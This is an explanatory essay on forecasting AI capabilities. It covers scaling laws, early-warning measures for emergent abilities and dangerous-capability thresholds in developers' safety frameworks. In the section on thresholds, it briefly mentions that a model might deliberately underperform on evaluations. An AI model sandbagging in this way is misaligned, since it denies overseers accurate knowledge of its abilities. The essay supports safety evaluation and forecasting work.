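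Models with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation was 0.93 for short reinforcement learning and 0.99 for long, where 1 would mean that the loss ranked the models perfectly. The loss predicted the final scores better than the scores just before reinforcement learning. So an all-or-nothing metric and a second stage of training don't by themselves make forecasting impossible. The same pattern appeared in checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model trained mostly on mathematical text.

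These conditions also make prediction easier. Within each experiment the models shared one source of data, and the chess analysis used puzzles of medium difficulty, which the models could partly solve. The rate of improvement was harder to predict on easy puzzles, where the stronger models had nearly perfect scores. The result also depends on how success is measured. Reinforcement learning raised the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt, but in the larger models it barely changed the share solved at least once in 16 attempts. Shen and colleagues found that on hard puzzles, reinforcement learning made some neglected correct moves more likely but also reinforced some wrong ones.

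Changing a pretraining setting can lower a model's loss but worsen its task scores after fine-tuning. One such setting is weight decay, which pulls a network's parameters towards zero during training. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied it in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* and then fine-tuned the resulting models. For a 1-billion-parameter model with a long pretraining run, the usual value of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

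Task scores measured before reinforcement learning can also be misleading. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reports a finding by Kang and colleagues that models that outscore others after fine-tuning sometimes score below them after reinforcement learning. Qu bases an explanation of what reinforcement learning can achieve on the fact that it can reward only solutions the model produces.

Two pretrained models could both score 0 on a test of 100 problems even if one solves such problems once in 1,000 attempts and the other once in a million. In 10,000 practice attempts during reinforcement learning, the first will succeed about ten times, which gives the training program successes to reinforce. The second has a 1% chance of succeeding even once. After this training, the first might be good at the task while the second still fails. So even if the success rate of pretrained models rises smoothly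 with scale, the scores of the finished models could jump.

Qu tested the idea on three small language models, using artificial tasks that combine simple operations. Some checkpoints could carry out every operation reliably but never produced a complete solution during training, and reinforcement learning failed to improve them. A modest amount of training on combined operations, enough to produce an occasional success, led to large gains. Knowing that a model has all the components of an ability is therefore not enough to forecast that reinforcement learning will teach the model to combine them.

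On this view, a forecaster should look at how often the pretrained model succeeds when it has many attempts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) supports this. Early checkpoints that did better with several attempts before reinforcement learning generally did better after it.

Predicting which problems a model will learn to solve is harder. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) examined eighteen runs of further training on two base models. Independent runs on the same base model tended to fix the same problems, but the problems fixed differed between the two base models. The best predictor was how other models trained from the same base had performed, which a forecaster doesn't know when the base model is new.

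Exam scores are a weak guide to how well a model will do open-ended tasks such as giving medical advice. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, found only a weak correlation between base models' scores on tests such as MMLU and the quality of their fine-tuned versions' medical answers. They made much better predictions by checking whether the base model gave a good response a higher probability than a slightly flawed one. This measure had a correlation of 0.91 with later performance on a test of following complicated instructions.

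A forecaster could also estimate the highest score anyone is likely to reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, instead of predicting one model's score. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used thousands of finished models to estimate the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of compute. They fitted this boundary to older models and checked it against newer ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models under the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%.

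On difficult maths problems, newer models kept scoring above the boundary at the same level of compute. Models that had only been pretrained scored well below it in maths but close to it on a knowledge test. Maths scores therefore depend heavily on what developers do after pretraining, and a forecast based on compute goes out of date as their methods improve.

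## Which measures give warning of an ability before it appears?

In 2020, a forecaster could extrapolate little from the addition scores of the six smallest GPT-3 models, so any warning had to come from a different measure of those models. Since then, researchers have counted very rare successes, trained small models on the task itself, checked how well a model follows someone else's solution, and watched for the parts of a network that an ability will use.

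### Counting rare successes

A language model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it assigns, so repeated attempts at a problem can give different answers. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) used repeated attempts to measure success rates far too low for an ordinary test to detect. A model attempts a problem until it has succeeded r times, and its score is r/K, where K is the number of attempts. With r = 1, a model that first succeeds on its 400th attempt scores 0.25%. The researchers set r to 1 or 2 and allowed up to about 100,000 attempts.

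Unlike edit distance, this measures the score that users care about, so nobody has to convert it. Hu and colleagues expected it to follow

success rate ≈ exp(−c·N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants for each task. They trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, fitted the formula without the largest model, and then predicted that model's score. They tried one curve for the whole test and then a separate curve for each problem, since easy problems improve sooner than hard ones.

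| Task | Measured | Forecast, one curve | Forecast, curve per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code (models trained on code) | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| Writing code (models trained on code and general text) | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Working out dates | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Naming films from emoji | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The best forecast was off by only 0.05% of the measured value, but the same method overshot by 19% on the film task. The forecasts also cover a short range, since the largest model used about 2.6 times as much compute as the next largest.

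The score r/K overestimates the true success rate when r is small, because one lucky early success can raise it so much. If a model solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts, its score averages about 0.7% with r = 1 and 0.2% with r = 2. The largest model's measured score has the same bias, so the forecast can still match it. The method doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide the small improvements it is meant to detect.

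Some tasks didn't follow the formula. On five of eight tasks that require a model to pick up an odd pattern from a few examples, success rates rose at an accelerating rate as the models grew. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues prove that needing several steps can't explain the acceleration. If each step follows the formula, progress on the whole task slows down, because the hardest step limits it. They suggest instead that a network may have two ways to solve a task, and that progress speeds up when the second overtakes the first. This explanation fits the curves, but they fitted it after seeing the results and did not use it to predict anything.

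GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition accelerated in the same way. Fitted to the scores of the six smallest models, the formula forecasts about 3% for the largest, which scored 80.4%. More attempts would have made the six small scores more precise but could hardly have closed that gap. Our forecaster could have learned from them that the models were improving at addition, but not that the largest would be good at it.

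Repeated sampling can also give warning about a single finished model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work by Jones and colleagues, who used a small sample of queries to estimate the risk of rare harmful answers when users send up to 1,000 times as many queries.

### Training small models on the task

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more training examples bring it forward further. They treat the score as flat until the pretraining loss falls to a turning point E, after which it rises in a straight line. The turning point depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

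E(D) = k·(ln D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants for the task. Suppose that k is 0.05, α is 1 and C is 1.6. Models fine-tuned on 4,000 examples then start to improve at a loss of 2.01, and models fine-tuned on 500 at a loss of 1.91. To forecast what happens without fine-tuning, one sets D to the number of worked examples in the prompt. With six, the turning point is 1.69.

The researchers fitted this law to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model that did little or no better than guessing, then checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the forecast came within 0.1 of the true turning point. They then left out the later checkpoints to see how early the forecast would still work. On MMLU, the ability first appeared at 4.3 times the compute of the best model they needed for the forecast. The ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on a test of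 whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

An error of 0.1 in the loss can matter in practice, because a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in model size. Meta's LLaMA 2 models, which have up to 70 billion parameters, solved at most 0.16% of the programming problems in a benchmark called APPS. In their most ambitious forecast, Snell and colleagues predicted that the score would start to rise once the loss was about 0.15 lower. They estimated that this would take a model with roughly 325 billion parameters (between 250 and 500 billion), more than four times as many as the largest LLaMA 2 model. They had no model of that size to test the forecast on.

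The law predicts where a score will start to rise, but not how high it will go. It also requires access to the model's parameters and training examples, often at least a few hundred. Nobody knows quite why it works. Fine-tuning might speed up a change inside the network, or it might bring out an ability the network already has.

### Following an expert's solution

A model that can't solve a problem may still give the correct next step a high probability when someone else has written the earlier steps. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) built their measures on this idea in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They run a model over an expert's written solution and record, at each token, the probabilities it gives to the possible next tokens. Because the model doesn't write anything, the test takes little compute, and the model's early mistakes can't affect later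 steps.

For a solution of T tokens, each measure is a weighted average:

Φ = s · (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_T m_T) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_T)

Here m is a number that describes the model's prediction at one token, w is the weight of that token, and s is +1 or −1, chosen so that higher values are better. The number m might be the loss, or it might be 1 if the expert's token is among the model's five most likely tokens and 0 otherwise. The weights might be larger for rare tokens, or for tokens where the model is uncertain. Ten choices of m and eight of w give 80 measures.

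Suppose an expert's solution contains the words "subtract the squares". We can take m to be 1 divided by the rank of the expert's token among the model's predictions. We can take w to be the model's uncertainty at that point, measured by the entropy of its predictions on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Expert's token | Rank in the model's predictions | m | w | w × m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| subtract | 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
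| the | 1 | 1.00 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| squares | 2 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.200 |

The weights add up to 1, so the score is 0.425. With equal weights, the score would be 0.58, because the easy word "the" would count as much as the choice to subtract.

Patel and colleagues first used the measures to rank 18 reasoning models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. The expert solutions came from three strong open models, and the researchers kept the incorrect solutions because real experts also make mistakes. They used data from four benchmarks and a random 60% of the models to learn how to combine the measures, then ranked all 18 models on the other two benchmarks. They repeated this for every choice of four benchmarks.

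| Basis for the ranking | Average rank correlation with true scores |
|---|---|
| Loss on general web text | 0.36 |
| Best single measure | 0.54 |
| Best combination of three measures | 0.78 |
| All 80 measures combined | 0.81 |

Web-text loss was a weak baseline here because the models came from six families and had different kinds of further training, while loss is a good guide to ability mainly among models trained on the same data. Still, a developer choosing between such models needs something that works across families, and the combined measures did. No single measure was best for every benchmark.

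The second experiment is closer to an early warning, because it used models too small to do well on the tests. Developers often choose between collections of training text before they train a large model. Patel and colleagues took 25 collections and tried to predict which would give better models with 1 billion parameters, using models with only 4 to 90 million. With about one hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute, their best measure put more than 85% of the 300 pairs in the right order. Ranking the collections by the small models' benchmark scores needed roughly 10,000 times as much compute to match that accuracy. However, that measure was the best of the 80 on this same comparison, and a developer would have to choose one before knowing the results.

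The third experiment used checkpoints from the first 80,000 of OLMo-3-7B's 1.4 million training steps to predict the model's final scores, an 18-fold extrapolation. Across ten multiple-choice benchmarks, the average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from the loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute.

The errors varied widely around the average. The new measure gave the best forecast on five of the ten benchmarks. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, its forecast was off by 0.3 points, compared with 9.4 for the loss. But HellaSwag scores were already following a clear trend in the early checkpoints, so this success doesn't show that the method can forecast a jump. On an easy science test, the forecast from the loss was better, off by 0.1 points compared with 4.9 for the new measure. On the hard reasoning benchmarks, Patel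 and colleagues accurately extrapolated the measures to about four times the compute, but did not extrapolate the models' accuracy.

### Learning from earlier training runs

All these forecasts assume a particular kind of curve, but Lourie and colleagues found that simple curves fit only a minority of tasks. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network to make the forecast instead. They trained it on data from 144 runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each tested on 66 tasks. For a new run, the network takes the task scores from the first 20% of training and the probabilities the model gives to about 256,000 words of ordinary text, and predicts the rest of the score curve with a range of uncertainty.

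The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points. S-shaped curves that convert loss into a score had an average error of 3.56 points, even though they used the true future loss. About 78% of the actual scores fell inside ranges meant to contain 80% of them. The network also worked on larger models and on one that isn't a pure transformer.

About 90% of the improvement came from more flexible use of the score history, and only 10% from the word probabilities. That makes the method less promising for an ability that hasn't appeared, because the ability's score history is flat. A missed jump would also barely change the average error, since being wrong by 50 points on one task in 66 would add less than 0.8 points.

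### Watching the mechanism form

If an ability depends on a mechanism that takes time to form, a measure of that mechanism, called a progress measure, could give warning while the score is still flat. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies two for a small transformer that learns to add as if on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 50 = 37. The network first memorises its training examples and starts to get new sums right only much later.

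By taking the finished network apart, they found that it places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation, using five particular frequencies. This gave them two tests to run on earlier checkpoints:

- The restricted loss keeps only the part of the output that uses the five frequencies. It falls as the mechanism forms.
- The excluded loss removes that part and tests the network on its training examples. It rises as the network comes to rely on rotation instead of memory.

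The network memorised the examples during the first 1,400 passes through the training data. The mechanism then formed gradually until about pass 9,400, while the loss on new sums stayed flat. That loss dropped afterwards, as the network shed what it had memorised.

These measures would have given thousands of passes' warning, but nobody could have calculated them during training because they depend on five frequencies found in the finished network. Nanda and colleagues also say they could not have predicted when the change would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* finds the same weakness in nearly all the evidence that internal changes give early warning, because researchers identify the mechanism after training and then look for it in saved checkpoints.

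Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, forecast when induction would appear during training, using a precursor that researchers already knew about. An induction head relies on an earlier head that attends to the preceding token. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seed, and set an alarm for when the earlier head reached a fixed strength. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, typically 975 steps after the alarm. Howe then fixed a forecast window of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm and tested it on new runs. Induction appeared within the window in 10 of 10 wider models and 9 of 10 models trained on a different artificial language.

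The rule failed when Howe halved the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters), which more than doubled the gap. A proportional rule, in which induction appears at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm, worked better. An alarm at step 5,000, for example, would put induction between steps 5,550 and 6,800. The proportional rule was right in all five runs of a further test, but it covers one elementary ability in very small models.

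### Ranking models and dating a jump

Howe's experiment also shows that a measure can rank models very well and still give almost no warning. An alarm based on the training loss ranked the 30 runs as accurately as the earlier head did, with a rank correlation of 0.977 for both. But the alarm typically went off only 50 steps before induction appeared, when the change was already under way.

*Signal and Noise* (2025) likewise treats choosing the better of two datasets and predicting a larger model's score as separate uses of small experiments. A forecaster who overestimates every model's score by 20 points still ranks the models correctly, but predicting when a jump will come requires an accurate estimate of the scale at which it happens. How far ahead the methods can predict varies greatly with which of these tasks they are used for.

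| Method | What it forecast | How far ahead | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare successes (Hu and colleagues) | A larger model's success rate | 2.6 times the compute | A way to check many answers, and a task that guessing can't pass |
| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | Where the score starts to rise | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute | Training examples for the task |
| Expert solutions (Patel and colleagues) | Which training text gives better models | About 100,000 times the compute | Expert solutions |
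| Expert solutions (Patel and colleagues) | Later scores in the same run | 18 times the training steps | Expert solutions and early scores |
| Learned forecaster (Hu, Pan and colleagues) | Later scores in the same run | Up to 5 times the training steps | Early scores and many past runs |
| Known precursor (Howe) | When induction appears | About 1.2 times the training steps | A known mechanism |

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) mentions a proposal by Stumpf and Porter that a power law is scientifically useful only if it extrapolates at least a hundredfold. Of the measures discussed here, only the ranking of training texts extrapolates that far. Predicting when an ability will appear is also harder because a single training run may not be typical. Baherwani and colleagues found that, with some random seeds, their smaller models never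 learned to copy a string.

### Does the measure follow the ability?

A measure can be easy to predict and still be a poor guide to the ability. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* raises this objection and adds that nobody had established whether the proposed progress measures avoid the problem. The objection could apply to measuring how well a model follows an expert's solution. A model might predict each next step well because the earlier steps make it obvious, yet be unable to find the first step alone. The correlation of 0.81 suggests that finished models that follow solutions well usually also solve problems well, but this may not hold for a model that is still far from solving anything.

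Howe tested the objection by training models that could not learn induction because their training text contained no repetition. In a simple artificial language, the alarm did not go off in any of the ten runs. Howe then designed a language in which knowing the preceding token is useful in itself. The earlier head formed anyway, and the alarm went off in all ten runs although the models never learned induction. Without the runs in which models could not learn induction, the original alarm would have looked perfectly reliable. The false alarms disappeared when the alarm also required a slight improvement in copying at the same time.

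Nanda and colleagues have better evidence that their measures track the ability, since removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing the others slightly improved it. Repeated sampling doesn't need such evidence because it measures success at the task itself. Yet even this direct measure was a poor basis for forecasting the tasks where progress accelerated.

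The other objection is that researchers chose most of these measures for abilities they already knew about. There is some evidence that measures chosen this way can also work on new tests. Patel and colleagues' combinations worked on benchmarks not used to choose them, although the correlation for three measures was 0.78, compared with 0.88 when the researchers chose them using all the results. The learned forecaster did slightly better on 13 tasks withheld from its training than on the rest. In both cases, though, the new tests were similar in kind to the old ones.

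If people can describe an ability that no model yet has, specialists could write solutions or training examples in advance, as Patel and colleagues suggest for fields such as drug discovery. These would be enough to apply Patel and colleagues' method or fine-tuning, but not to confirm that either works in the new field. If nobody has thought of the ability, there is no task to sample, solution to read or mechanism to look for.

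## What should a capability forecast specify if jumps depend on the description?

Suppose a developer must decide, before training a larger model, whether to prepare safeguards against a capability the model might have. A forecaster predicts that the per-token probability will rise smoothly. Even if that is correct, the safeguards matter only if the model can complete the whole task. The forecaster therefore has to convert the per-token estimate and its uncertainty into a forecast of the task score.

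### A small error in a smooth measure

If errors on different tokens are independent, the exact-match score on answers of L tokens is S = p^L, where p is the per-token probability. Taking logarithms gives ln S = L ln p, so for small errors

ΔS/S ≈ L × Δp/p

A relative error in p produces a relative error about L times as large in the score. For example, a forecast of p = 0.95 ± 0.01 has a relative error of about 1%.

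| Tokens in the answer | Score if p = 0.94 | Score if p = 0.95 | Score if p = 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 95% | 96% |
| 10 | 54% | 60% | 66% |
| 50 | 4.5% | 7.7% | 13% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.7% |

For 50 tokens, the rule gives an error of about 53% in either direction. The true range is from 41% below the central score to 69% above it, because the rule is exact only for very small errors.

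Reporting p instead of the score makes the forecast look more precise without adding any information about the model. Suppose the developer wants safeguards if the model gets more than 10% of the 50-token answers right. By the formula, this requires p to be above 0.955. If the forecast errors follow a bell curve and the 95% range for p is 0.94 to 0.96, the model has a 16% chance of exceeding that threshold, whichever metric the forecaster uses.

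A finer metric helps measure existing models more precisely. In 1,000 answers of 50 tokens, counting correct answers estimates a score of 7.7% with a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. Counting correct tokens and applying the formula halves the standard error to about 0.4 points, provided the formula holds.

If the formula is only approximate, the forecast should also account for the formula's error. Suppose earlier conversions from p to S were typically off by a factor of 1.65 in either direction. Combining this with the error in p raises the chance of crossing the 10% line from 16% to about 32%. If the safeguards cost a fifth as much as the harm they would prevent, they are worth preparing when that chance is above 20%. The developer should therefore prepare them, even though the central forecast is still 7.7%.

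### Five things to state

The developer needs to know which task the forecast covers, which metric and pass threshold define success, what the horizontal axis measures, how the forecaster converted the smooth measure into a score, and how likely a single training run is to succeed. A forecaster predicting GPT-3's three-digit addition from the six smallest models might have stated these as follows.

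| Item | What the forecast could have stated | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Sums of two numbers from 0 to 999, with fifty worked examples in the prompt | With no examples, the largest model's score falls from 80.4% to 34.2% |
| Metric and pass threshold | Exact match, with a pass at 50% | With a pass at 5%, the 13-billion-parameter model already has the ability |
| Horizontal axis | Number of parameters, with 300 billion tokens of training text | Better or more plentiful text could bring the ability to a smaller model |
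| Link function and its error | The curve that Hu and colleagues later proposed for success rates, with its record on other tasks | Fitted to the six smallest models, it forecasts about 3% for the largest |
| Chance that a run succeeds | Unknown, with one model of each size | A second run of the same size might have scored differently |

Someone who trains only one large model needs the last item more than an average over many runs. If 70% of runs learn the task, each of those has a 90% chance of passing, and the others always fail, then the next run has a 63% chance of passing.

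Many public forecasts predict capabilities by calendar date, which adds uncertainty about the developer's schedule. In August 2026, FutureSearch, a forecasting company, judged Google to be far behind the leading language models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon became generally available on October 13, five months before the start of FutureSearch's 80% range. FutureSearch could grade the miss because it had stated a range of dates, but the miss isn't enough to tell whether it misjudged Google's technical progress or its release plans. A forecast against training compute would have separated the two.

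### Why a forecaster needs two levels

A capability forecaster often needs to relate the parts to the whole, which is the situation Gershenson's pragmatic account describes. Fine-level measures, such as per-token probabilities, can be extrapolated while the task score is still zero. The decision to prepare safeguards depends on the coarse level, the share of tasks solved. A forecaster who reports only one level leaves out the link function that connects the two, where most of the error can enter.

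The account also suggests that a second level is unnecessary once a score has started to rise. A forecaster may then be able to relate the score directly to compute, as Krajewski and colleagues did, and leave out token probabilities. But the account doesn't determine which fine measure to use, because that depends on which measure has predicted the score before.

### How much did OpenAI's agents improve?

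In November 2026, *Research acceleration* estimated how often OpenAI's coding agents complete research tasks without human help, grouping the tasks by how long a person would need. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Which group improved more depends on the metric. The last row below uses log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)) for a success rate q, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

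| Measure of improvement | Two to four hours | Four to eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 23 | 22 |
| Share of failures removed | 30% | 25% |
| Success rate multiplied by | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Change in log-odds | 1.05 | 1.28 |

The shorter tasks improved slightly more by the top two measures, and the longer ones by the bottom two.

The choice also affects the forecast. The same gain on the shorter tasks over the next seven months would bring the success rate in May 2027 to 69% if the gain is measured in percentage points, 71% if it is measured in log-odds, and 92% if it is treated as another doubling. Two measurements aren't enough to tell which is right, but the rate can't keep doubling for long, because doubling again from 92% would take it above 100%.

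The tasks may also have changed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the figures don't isolate a change in capability. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Suppose researchers gave agents only these two kinds of work. If the share of monitoring rose from 30% to 60%, overall success would rise from 41% to 57% with no improvement in the agents. If researchers instead assigned harder work, the overall rate would understate any improvement.

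A forecast should also define "success", including whether it counts tasks completed with human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report in the same series from September, found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over six months involved at least one human intervention. Counting only unaided successes would have cut the success rate on these tasks by more than half.

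The pass threshold matters even more when the result is a length of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's X% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes about X% of the time. OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of the tasks in the two-to-four-hour group, but figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) imply an 80% horizon of only about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Reports may therefore describe the same agents as able to handle tasks of a few hours or a few minutes, depending on the threshold.

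Naam mainly criticises the link function, which some forecasters use to convert a general capability index into a time horizon, based on how the two relate on benchmark tasks. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, this gives horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's for matching models. Naam suggests that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier.

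Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible. If 15% of the tasks researchers request were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. That would shorten the internal horizon without showing that the agents are weak. Even so, the comparison is a reason to check a conversion fitted on benchmarks against ordinary work before applying it there.

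### Did Gemini 4 Argon jump?

A capability index combines many tests into one number. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows that the company's internal index had been rising at a steady rate, but Argon scored above the trend. Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and attributes the higher score to more computing power and organisational investment. If that is right, plotting the index against training compute instead of the date might remove part of the gap between Argon's score and the trend.

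Whether Argon looks like a jump on public indices depends on the index and on which earlier models one includes. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), it scored 53, 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's previous model outside its smaller Flash class. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 41, so including it splits the 23-point jump into steps of 11 and 12.

The change looks ordinary on another index, compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page lists a score of 156 for that model, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report 166 for Argon. Ten points in just under eight months is a rate of about 15 or 16 points a year. Epoch AI measured a rate of 14 points a year for the best available models after the introduction of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

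A dispute about Anthropic's models depends on the same choice. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, graphed the models' scores on a capability index and argued that a single jump was not the whole explanation. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post, redraws the graph with only the public models, only one class of model, or no trend lines. It suggests that a jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fits quite well. With so few points, neither reading is secure, and a forecaster should at least state which models the trend line includes.

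An index can also hide a jump in one ability. Mantell and Stewart give the example of *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game that the leading models had trouble beating at first. Half a year later, the leading models won more than nine in ten games at the basic difficulty. If a test like this were one of twenty equally weighted tests in an index, a rise from 5% to 90% would lift the average by only about four points.

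Two models with the same index score can differ greatly on a single test. Gemini 3.1 Pro and a model that Anthropic released in the same month both score 156 on Epoch AI's index, but Gemini scored 51% on chess puzzles and the Anthropic model scored 21%. Even a perfect forecast of the index score would have left a wide range of possible chess scores.

However, if many unrelated tests rise together, an index of them can reveal a broad change that is hard to distinguish from noise on any single test. A developer should therefore forecast the index and, separately, each ability that would require safeguards.

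### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for specific dangers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information; cybersecurity; machine-learning research; and harmful manipulation. It also includes an exploratory approach to misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company assesses new models against its main thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels.

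OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses levels such as High and Critical, and a model can have different levels in different areas. For example, OpenAI treated GPT-5.2-Codex as High in biology but judged it below High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity.

These assessments test models that already exist. They can show that a model has reached a level, but not how likely the next model is to reach it. A test can also miss an ability if the evaluators don't draw it out or the model deliberately underperforms. Google DeepMind's Argon report covers both problems in its assessment of chemical and biological risks.

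A company can still act before the evidence is complete. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and moved work on it into more secure research environments. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2% in the following week. Other models took up about 85% of the difference, so the total hardly changed. If restrictions mostly redirect computing power, a fairly low probability of danger may be enough to justify them, though delaying the restricted model is still a drawback. This was early detection rather than a forecast, because the model already existed and could be tested.

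METR came closer to forecasting in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It considered the model's results, the trend in capabilities, and what OpenAI told it about expected capabilities. It said it could not rule out significant breaks in the trend, for instance from an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power. One danger it considered was AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without it.

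Such a threshold can turn steady progress into a steep rise. If agents do a share f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f).

| Share of the work automated | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 60% | 2.5 times |
| 70% | 3.3 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |

Raising the automated share from 50% to 60% increases the speed-up from 2 to 2.5 times, while raising it from 80% to 90% increases the speed-up from 5 to 10 times. This calculation is simplified, since agents take time and experiments need computing power however quickly someone writes the code. But it shows why forecasting the automated share is not enough to forecast the speed-up. If the forecast share is 90%, an error of five percentage points either way means the speed-up could be anywhere from about 7 to 20 times.

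### Do smooth indices reassure?

A steady index offers some reassurance about a broad threshold such as general research ability, because reaching that threshold requires progress on many kinds of work, and a sudden improvement in one kind would probably not be enough. OpenAI similarly predicted in its September report that the least automatable tasks will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. Google DeepMind found that agents were automating some components of AI research, but people remained involved and the research as a whole had not sped up significantly. If that pattern continues, an index built from separate tasks will tend to rise before the whole process speeds up, giving developers time to respond.

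But once agents can do nearly everything else, removing the last bottleneck would greatly speed up the whole process, even if the index hardly moved. A steady trend in the past also doesn't guarantee that the slope will stay the same. By Epoch AI's figures, models without extended reasoning improved by 6 points a year. A forecaster who extended that line for two years after reasoning models arrived would have been 16 points too low, which is more than the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Argon.

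Measurement may also get worse when it matters most. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

A smooth index is much less reassuring about a narrow danger, such as a model finding a particular kind of software flaw, because the danger depends on only one ability, which the index may give little weight or leave out. A developer worried about such an ability needs a test for it, a finer measure that starts to change before the test score does, and an estimate of how often forecasts from that measure have been wrong.
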